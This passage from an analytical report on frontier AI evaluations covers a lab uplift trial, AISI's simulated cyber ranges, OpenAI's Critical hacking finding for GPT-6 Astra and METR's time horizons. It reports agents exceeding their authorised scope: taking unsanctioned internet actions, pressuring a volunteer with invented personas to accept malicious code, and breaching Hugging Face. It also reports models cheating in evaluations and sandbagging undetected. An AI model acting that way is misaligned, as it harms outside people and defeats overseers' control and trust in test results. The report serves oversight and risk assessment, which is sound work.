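| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most experts had expected AI to help much more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of novices would complete the core tasks with only the internet and 27 per cent with AI. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 per cent. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8 and 16 per cent.

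### What four successes against five can show

The trial is strong evidence against an effect as large as the forecasters expected. If AI had given novices a 27 per cent chance of success, about 21 of the 77 would have completed the core tasks. The probability of four or fewer doing so would be about one in a million.

The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but two more successes in the AI group would have raised that ratio to about 1.2. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI either cutting a novice's chances of success by three quarters or more than doubling them.

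Hong and colleagues calculated how often a trial of this size would detect a real effect. If AI doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would find a significant difference only 36 per cent of the time. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17 per cent, the trial would find one 73 per cent of the time.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent. About 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference 90 per cent of the time. The tasks turned out to be much harder than the pilot tests suggested. By a similar calculation, detecting a doubling from a success rate of 6.6 per cent takes about 350 people in each group.

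Regulators who use the benchmark dose act on the unfavourable end of its interval. If a developer had to do the same with this trial, it would have to assume that AI could make novices 2.6 times as likely to succeed. A larger trial might lower that figure.

#### The estimate of 1.4 times

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which uses each task's results to inform the estimates for the others and allows for differences in skill between participants. For the three core tasks together, they estimated that AI made success 1.32 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

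They also used it to predict the effect of AI on a "typical" task of the same kind that wasn't in the trial. The estimate was 1.42 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all. This is the effect on a single task, so it isn't equivalent to the direct comparison of success at all three core tasks, although the upper limits are the same. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and five tasks are few for estimating what is typical. Still, the estimate uses far more of the data than a comparison of four successes with five.

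Other results also suggest that AI helped a little. Participants with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80 per cent of the AI group and 62.5 per cent of the internet group succeeded at this task, a statistically significant difference. When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher success rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who gets far in a task counts as a success at every earlier step.

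These results bear on whether Opus 4 needed its ASL-3 safeguards. In Anthropic's trial, people who used Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high on their written plans as people who didn't. The laboratory estimate of 1.4 times suggests that much of this advantage disappears in practical work, but Anthropic's trial scored plans, while the laboratory figure measures the chance of completing a task. Participants in the laboratory could also switch between models, and Claude models produced only about a quarter of the text participants received. The laboratory trial makes it less likely that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but can't rule that out.

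### Why AI helped so little

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the kind that people pick up by watching and practising. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Another is poor elicitation, since novices may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. In the AI group, 40 per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. However, people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

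A third explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports what researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found when they reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the lab work. A computer can do that part, so tacit knowledge shouldn't matter.

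The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Since only 12 of them completed the task, it looked as if most had failed at the practical work. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. That makes the success rate for the practical work 41 per cent (12 out of 29) rather than 21 per cent (12 out of 56).

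The 41 per cent may overestimate what the others could have done, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, the difference matters for predictions. If poor manual skill were the main obstacle, a better model would change little, but newer models can correct bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope better with badly worded questions.

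The UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. It also found that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. Neither finding necessarily contradicts the trial. Writing a procedure is different from carrying it out, and the second finding doesn't show how many novices would have succeeded without AI. In the 2025 trial, 69 per cent of the AI group managed to grow cells, but so did 55 per cent of the others.

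### A result about models already replaced

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Righetti counted four new frontier models released during the trial. The AI group received GPT-5 on 7 August, with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, in the final week. Adding them kept the trial up to date, but the results therefore come from a changing mix of models, most of them older than GPT-5.

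Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4. By then Google had released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. If a model's ability to help novices doubled every four months, as some estimates suggest for time horizons, it would grow by a factor of

2^(9/4) ≈ 4.8

in nine months. Nobody has shown that help with laboratory work grows at that rate, or even steadily. But a developer that relied on such a trial for its warnings would need a safety buffer wide enough to cover nine months of progress, before allowing any time to build safeguards.

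A reassuring result also goes out of date faster than an alarming one. If 2025 models had helped novices a great deal, people could reasonably have assumed that 2026 models would too. The finding that they helped only a little is much weaker evidence about later models.

The most realistic test is therefore of little use for deciding whether to release a particular model, but it is more useful for checking the faster tests. Before the trial, people could only guess how much a model that scored well on virology questions would help a novice in a laboratory. They now have one measurement, and with several they could begin to estimate how much help to expect from a model with a given score.

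### Preparing the next trial in advance

Righetti proposes that researchers run a laboratory trial about every six months, while developers continue to test each model with written questions. The first trial took almost eight months to run and publish. If later trials took as long, results for a model released just after one trial began could take nearly 14 months. He also suggests a continuous trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, with new participants joining throughout and trying new models as they appear.

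Much of the work could be done before a model exists. Active Site's tasks and marking criteria can be reused, and METR thinks a permanent team could work faster without losing rigour. An ethics board could approve a standing protocol in which only the list of models changes, much as the board for the 2025 trial approved amendments to the original plan. Researchers could also keep a waiting list of volunteers. Each trial would need new ones, because people who have spent eight weeks in a laboratory are no longer novices. The trial itself would still take eight weeks, which is longer than most developers wait before a release.

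Righetti accepts that some models will therefore be in use before anyone has tested them in a laboratory. He thinks this may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the developer can tighten its safeguards later. A company can't do that once it has published a model's weights. He also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, and to consider in advance which results should trigger their use.

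The survey by Parry and colleagues offers a starting point for choosing such a result. They asked forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, rising to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of novices completed the core tasks with AI and 5 per cent without. If such an outbreak cost $1 trillion, the extra 0.4 percentage points would add an expected loss of $4 billion in that year alone, about 2,000 times what the trial cost. The figure is very rough, because the forecasters had been badly wrong about the first trial, but it suggests that a fivefold uplift would justify expensive safeguards.

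Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study, but nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models by early November 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues were still writing about such trials as something for the future at that time. Forecasters who knew the 2025 results expected only 7 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. That forecast may be too low if bad advice held participants back as much as their notebooks suggest.

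The trade-off between realism and speed is easier to manage in tests of hacking, because a model can attempt a simulated attack by itself, without researchers having to recruit novices or grow cells.

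## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, often gets access to a new model only shortly before its release. It therefore decided early on to automate its hacking tests, as a member of its staff explains in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag challenges like Google DeepMind's. AISI reported in December 2025 that models completed its apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024.

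A capture-the-flag challenge usually tests one skill, but a real attacker may have to complete dozens of steps on several machines. AISI built "The Last Ones" to test whether models could do that. It is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that people or models can attack. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

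AISI usually runs the strongest models ten times each, allowing up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the software shows the model whether it has completed the whole attack but not whether it has completed a step. The evaluators count completed steps for their own use.

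### Why counting steps gives earlier warning

A little arithmetic shows what the evaluators would miss if they recorded only complete attacks. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of completing each step, and its attempt ends at the first failure. Its chance of completing all 32 steps is *p*³², and the average number of steps it completes is

*p* × (1 − *p*³²) ÷ (1 − *p*).

| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of a complete attack |
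|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | Practically zero |
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |

A model whose success rate on each step rises from 50 to 90 per cent gets almost nine times as far on average. But it would still have about a 70 per cent chance of failing all ten attempts, so a pass-or-fail score would probably show no progress. A small further improvement would then make complete attacks common. The number of steps completed rises throughout, an advantage of partial credit that Google's multi-stage challenges lacked.

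Real steps aren't equally hard, and a single difficult one can stop every attempt. This happened on AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack involving industrial control systems. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested couldn't complete it because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. Its failure was therefore weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. Evaluators who know where a model stopped can restart it past that point to test whether it can complete the rest.

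### From two steps to a complete attack

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result on The Last Ones, completing an average of 15.6 steps. The best model 18 months earlier had completed fewer than 2, according to *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an online summary of advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency. Part of the increase came from larger token budgets. AISI gave the oldest models at most 10 million tokens per attempt, a tenth of what Opus 4.6 received.

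No model had yet completed the attack. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that GPT-5.5 also completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to separate models precisely. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45 per cent, their results would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The result on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement was real. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Anthropic gave the newer version to its outside partners. The institute's April results therefore came from a weaker model than the one those partners were using.

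McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so their results are lower bounds and might have been higher with more tokens. The other two had levelled off, the newer Mythos Preview at a high average and the much older Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low one.

AISI then built harder ranges. It spent five months on one called "Zero Energy" and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra also solved it in every completed run, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

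If only complete attacks count, the results went straight from none to all. Partial credit could have shown whether GPT-5.6 Sol was close, but it is harder to give on Zero Energy. The Last Ones has a planned route whose steps evaluators can list beforehand, whereas AISI did not deliberately build a way into Zero Energy. Evaluators would have to measure something else, such as how many protected systems the model had reached.

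### How much lead time the step counts gave

Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which averaged about 16 steps, in February 2026. It announced Mythos Preview, which could finish the attack, about two months later, on 7 April. AISI only published its results from the range in early 2026, so the low scores of 2024 didn't give the public an extra 18 months of warning.

Forecasters could have used the scores to predict that a complete attack was near. The average rose from 2 steps to 15.6 in 18 months, which is almost three doublings. At that rate it would reach 22 steps in another three months, and it took about two. A straight line through the same two results would have suggested more than eight months. The calculation with equal steps gives an even earlier date, because an average of 15 or 16 steps corresponds to a completion rate of about 20 per cent. By that calculation, the failure of Opus 4.6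 in all ten attempts was slightly unlucky, and forecasters should not have counted on the next model failing too.

Two months is enough time to issue advice or restrict access to a model, but much less than the seven months or more that Anthropic needed for its ASL-3 safeguards. A defender with thousands of old computers to replace may need even longer.

On 30 March, eight days before the announcement of Mythos Preview, AISI and the NCSC published joint advice on using AI to find weaknesses, investigate alerts and isolate suspicious programs. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* connects this advice to AISI's research on multi-step attacks, so the step counts probably influenced the advice. There is less reason to think they influenced Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to selected partners, because Anthropic had its own evidence. It said the model had found thousands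 of unknown software flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

Most of the other responses came after models could complete the attack. The British government tried using frontier models to defend its own systems. The case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* cites the institute's findings on Mythos and GPT-5.5 as background. In December, after the results from Zero Energy, the NCSC told organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

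AISI can test models and publish advice, but it can't delay a company's release, and no one was obliged to act when a model completed an agreed number of steps. A developer could have created that obligation by setting an alert threshold at an average of, say, 10 steps. Opus 4.6 would then have triggered a response in February, if no earlier model had already done so.

### What the simulation leaves out

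The Last Ones is easier to attack than many real networks. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker first has to gain. The network has no active defenders and lacks common security tools, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access.

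Defenders could make a large difference, because an attacker has to avoid them at every step. If defenders had a 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, about 19 per cent of otherwise successful attacks would still succeed. The newer Mythos Preview's success rate would fall from 60 per cent to about 12 per cent.

That could still help a criminal with many possible victims. An attacker who got into 20 such networks would expect to take over two or three of them. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* puts the price of one attempt at about £65 in March 2026, so attacking all 20 would cost about £1,300, plus the cost of getting in. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often defenders would catch a model on a network like this.

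Zero Energy fills some of the gaps with automated protection on its computers, separate networks for office work and research, and stricter controls on administrators. But it still has no human or AI defenders responding to the attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI also switched off one Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of their reach at the start.

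The NCSC's Peter Haigh therefore warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The lack of defenders gives a bank with a round-the-clock security team good reason to doubt that the results apply to it, but gives little reason for doubt to a small firm that has nobody watching its network.

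AISI has also used models to look for mistakes in the set-up of its own cloud computers, work it described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026). Finding a weakness is only part of an attack, but testing on a real system avoids the question of whether a simulated network is realistic.

### When the test causes the harm

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. Some of the AI agents under test, models working by themselves over many steps, had been targeting real people and organisations for three days.

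The institute had been comparing an existing range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence that the incident had harmed anyone, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

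Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. The runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind, and most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity. The 9 in 43 figure therefore doesn't show how often Mythos 5 does this in tests generally.

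AISI stopped all related evaluations and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It also cut off internal access to the most capable models. But nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. The staff had relied on general security monitoring, which detected the activity only afterward.

OpenAI had caused a more damaging incident earlier in July, when agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization*.

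AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not escaped from anything. It had also turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI couldn't be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

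The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It had reasons to reconsider sooner. In April, an agent that AISI had confined to a test environment worked out the institute's name and identified one of its staff. On 21 July, a week before the alert, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

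A result on The Last Ones could have triggered a new risk review. After Mythos Preview finished the attack in April, AISI knew that a model could take over a small, weakly defended network by itself. Evaluators could decide in advance that once any model does this, no model of similar or greater ability gets open internet access in a test until someone has reviewed the risk. Under that rule, the April result would have given the people running the tests a warning three months before the incident.

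### Realism and containment

To find out what a real attacker could do with a model, an evaluator has to test it under the conditions the attacker would have, including internet access and no safety filters. Otherwise, the test may understate the model's ability. But a capable model can do real damage under those conditions, and the risk is greatest with the models that most need testing.

In response, the institute chose to limit its agents' internet access but not remove it. In August it announced finer controls on which parts of the internet the agents could reach, and monitoring that could block an action during a test. It also said it would check that each task could be solved by the intended route and look through past evaluations for similar behaviour. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained, and later that month it published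 an investigation of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

Outside researchers may find results harder to compare if each organisation sets these limits differently. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, calls for an urgent discussion of common standards for internet access in its statement *Addressing Recent Incidents*. A standard could, for example, require that models get local copies of common software tools instead of a connection to the sites that host them. A safe substitute for the people an attacker might try to deceive would be harder to provide.

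Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI ran all its tests of Zero Energy without internet access. The two Astra models solved the range anyway, so the restriction didn't hide their ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret, because a real attacker could have let the model search for information or download more tools.

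## OpenAI's decision that it could not rule out a critical cyber capability

While GPT-6 Astra was still in development, OpenAI began to suspect that the model had reached the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out, and on 1 September it concluded that the model had reached that level. Google and Anthropic had each released a model under similar uncertainty about biological weapons. But Astra was unreleased, so OpenAI's first measures concerned training and testing inside the company.

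### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI judged Astra by its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy that began as the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). A model reaches the High level for hacking if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. It could do so by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws.

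A model can reach the Critical level in two ways. It can find zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and turn them into working exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. Roughly, a Critical model creates an unprecedented threat, whereas a High model lets people launch more of the attacks they already know.

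At the High level, OpenAI has to secure the model's weights and have safeguards against misuse before release. Before using the model widely inside the company, it also needs safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model taking harmful actions by itself. At the Critical level, it needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A model in training may run code on the company's computers for long periods, and one that can break into well-defended systems might break into OpenAI's own.

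The framework's appendix describes safeguards only for High models. For Critical hacking ability, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what a Critical standard would require. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

### Three precautionary decisions

OpenAI had acted on uncertain results before. In June 2025 it described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High level in biology. The next month it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology without firm evidence that the system had reached that level. In February 2026 it took the same precaution over the hacking ability of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High but not Critical.

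OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the suspicion about Astra within a day of the company forming it. The evidence came from experts' assessments and a few days of internal tests, and the announcement contained no scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

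OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments and limited access to networks and tools. It also began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated checks. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

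On 18 August a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting to move to the new environments. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed until their work met the requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, its suspicion about Astra and the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra had no part. Its two-week training pause followed the breach, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much it would have paused because of the capability tests alone.

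### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the finding of 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave more detail two days later. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The first three rows come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article that collects OpenAI's scores, and the last two come from tests by Irregular.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
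|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: exploiting known browser flaws | 100% | 78.5% |
| The same, with flaws disclosed in June–August 2026 | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym: exploiting known flaws in many kinds of software | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench: working out how a program functions without its source code, within four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking software like that used to contain models | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
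| FrontierCyber: attacking real software and devices | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attacks, average success | 59% | 27% |

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench overstates its ability. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and took control using a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built the second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra's score fell to 39 per cent, still more than three times Sol's, and it also found and used two zero-days during the test.

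Most of these tests don't closely match the Critical definition because they use known flaws, which the model doesn't have to discover. Sandbox Bench comes closer, since all but one of the flaws it uses were zero-days.

The expert-led trials came closer still. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that ran code outside the browser's protective sandbox. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account in less than 12 hours.

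Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is harder to reconcile with the Critical finding. Astra found zero-days in browsers, mobile devices and databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra's browser attack worked only because the sandbox was switched off for the test. Neither Astra nor Sol solved any of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. However, by the calculation the EPA uses for groups of animals, seven failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 41 per cent.

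Elicitation may explain part of the difference between Irregular's results and OpenAI's. Irregular tested without public internet access, whereas OpenAI's trials allowed web access and dozens of copies of the model working for many hours. One success against a hardened browser also counts for more than several failures elsewhere, because failures give only a lower bound on what the model can do. But the Critical definition requires success in "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes two in its expert trials. The company is also withholding the products' names while their makers repair the flaws, so outsiders can't yet check how well protected the targets were.

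The published evidence shows convincingly that Astra could do what the definition describes in some hardened systems, but not how many, and OpenAI hasn't published a number that would count as "many". The system card gives scores that would suggest Critical ability on the biology tests, such as 0.60 on a virus-engineering task where Astra scored 0.528, but gives none for the hacking tests. OpenAI may have set some privately, since its framework calls for them in automated tests, but outsiders can't tell whether it set them before seeing the results.

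### How much warning the High level gave

Almost seven months passed between OpenAI's first model classed as High for hacking and its finding that Astra was Critical. But OpenAI spent much of August gathering evidence about a model it already had, so Astra may well have had the ability on 7 August. In that case, the useful warning lasted about six months, less time than Anthropic needed to build its ASL-3 safeguards.

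OpenAI also had no good way of measuring how quickly models were approaching a critical cyber capability. Models had saturated the two main tests it used for the High level, a set of capture-the-flag challenges and a benchmark called CVE-Bench, and OpenAI retired both.

The safeguards for release were ready in time because OpenAI delayed the release until it considered them sufficient, but the safeguards for development were late. Before the summer, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and had not covered every training run or other use of models with tools. Astra may therefore have been at the Critical level for some time without the protections that level requires. OpenAI made up for the missing lead time by pausing, which limited the exposure only from August onward.

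For the public version, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and kept its classifiers in place. In a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol refused 59 per cent. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting past Astra's own refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore depends heavily on the classifiers, on monitoring and on closing abusive accounts.

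OpenAI also restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate efforts to find and repair flaws.

### What "cannot rule out" commits a developer to

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. OpenAI's framework has no such rule. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, can find that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper tests. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which the board of directors can reverse.

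Two other rules come close to covering this case. OpenAI has to start work on safeguards if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and it has to add extra protection during development if it forecasts that a model will reach Critical. A developer may be unable to rule out a capability even if it doesn't think the capability is likely, so OpenAI arguably acted earlier than its rules required.

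But the same wording let OpenAI avoid the strictest rule. If it had treated Astra as Critical on 7 August, it would have had to halt development until it had specified a Critical standard. Instead it continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls, and on 28 August it restarted its largest run, intended for future versions of Astra. Four days later it declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release. This doesn't clearly break the framework, because OpenAI had made no formal finding before September and had by then defined stronger security requirements. Still, "cannot rule out" triggered some of the consequences of a positive result while postponing the requirement to halt development.

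The phrase also leaves out how likely OpenAI thought Astra was to have the ability. A company could honestly use it at a probability of 2 per cent or 60 per cent. At 2 per cent, pausing the riskiest work might be a proportionate response, while at 60 per cent it would be hard to justify anything less than the full Critical rules. If developers published a probability with each such announcement, outsiders could compare these estimates with later findings and learn whether a developer tends to underestimate or overestimate the risk.

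Ruling out an ability may become even harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to sandbag (deliberately do badly in a test), could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. OpenAI has not shown that Astra does this uninstructed. Still, a low score from a model with this skill is weaker evidence of safety than the same score from a model without it. The framework calls for finding an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging, or else assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

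### Vague standards and the suspicion of publicity

Critics had complained about the framework long before Astra. When the second version appeared, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the standard for High safeguards "super vague". The standard requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and AI Lab Watch pointed out that this requirement would suit any level of ability equally well. The objection has become more serious now that OpenAI has used the same words to justify releasing a Critical model.

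A clearer standard would help in judging Astra's behaviour, because without a stated limit nobody can say which test results would have been bad enough to stop the release. OpenAI built a simulation with decoy targets, based on the test that had led to the Hugging Face breach. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. But AISI found that a pre-release Astra, without OpenAI's hacking classifiers, completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). Part of that gap may reflect Astra's greater skill, because a weaker model can try such an attack and fail. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability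 in other settings.

OpenAI said it made the August announcement because the public and security researchers should know about a possible shift in capabilities. Its later conduct supports this explanation better than the suspicion that the announcement was advertising. OpenAI delayed expensive training, withheld the functions it would have promoted in a marketing campaign, and accepted monitoring that may interrupt ordinary customers' work. The suspicion was reasonable at the time, because the announcement included no scores and a company that calls its model dangerously good at hacking is also calling it very good. A wish for publicity may still have influenced the timing or tone, but it doesn't explain these decisions.

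### The missing rewrite and the later Astra models

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that by 18 August the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching levels that it had mostly imagined in 2023. OpenAI had expected to finish this update before any model became Critical, but it was still unfinished when Astra became Critical. In November OpenAI described its protections for research, internal use and release, but it does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by then.

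The old framework has no level of hacking ability above Critical, so a much stronger successor to Astra would receive the same label. AISI's Zero Energy range doesn't separate GPT-6 Astra from the later GPT-6.2 Astra either, since both solved it. OpenAI's next decision to hold back a model depended on the model's behaviour rather than its level of hacking ability. It shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

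The EU's Code requires a company to define a new tier once a model reaches the company's highest existing one. For hacking, OpenAI could base the new tier on what its Critical definition does not specify: how many hardened systems a model can break into, how quickly, and whether it can still do so when defenders are responding.

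## METR's time horizon as a forecast

OpenAI could measure what GPT-6 Astra did in August 2026, but its tests gave it no good way to predict a year earlier when such a model would arrive. To predict this, evaluators need a measure they can apply to successive models, in a unit that keeps its meaning as models improve. The best-known attempt is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. If the doubling continues, anyone can estimate when models will reach a given horizon and check the estimate later.

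### How METR computes a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took while checking the task. The model then attempts each task six times.

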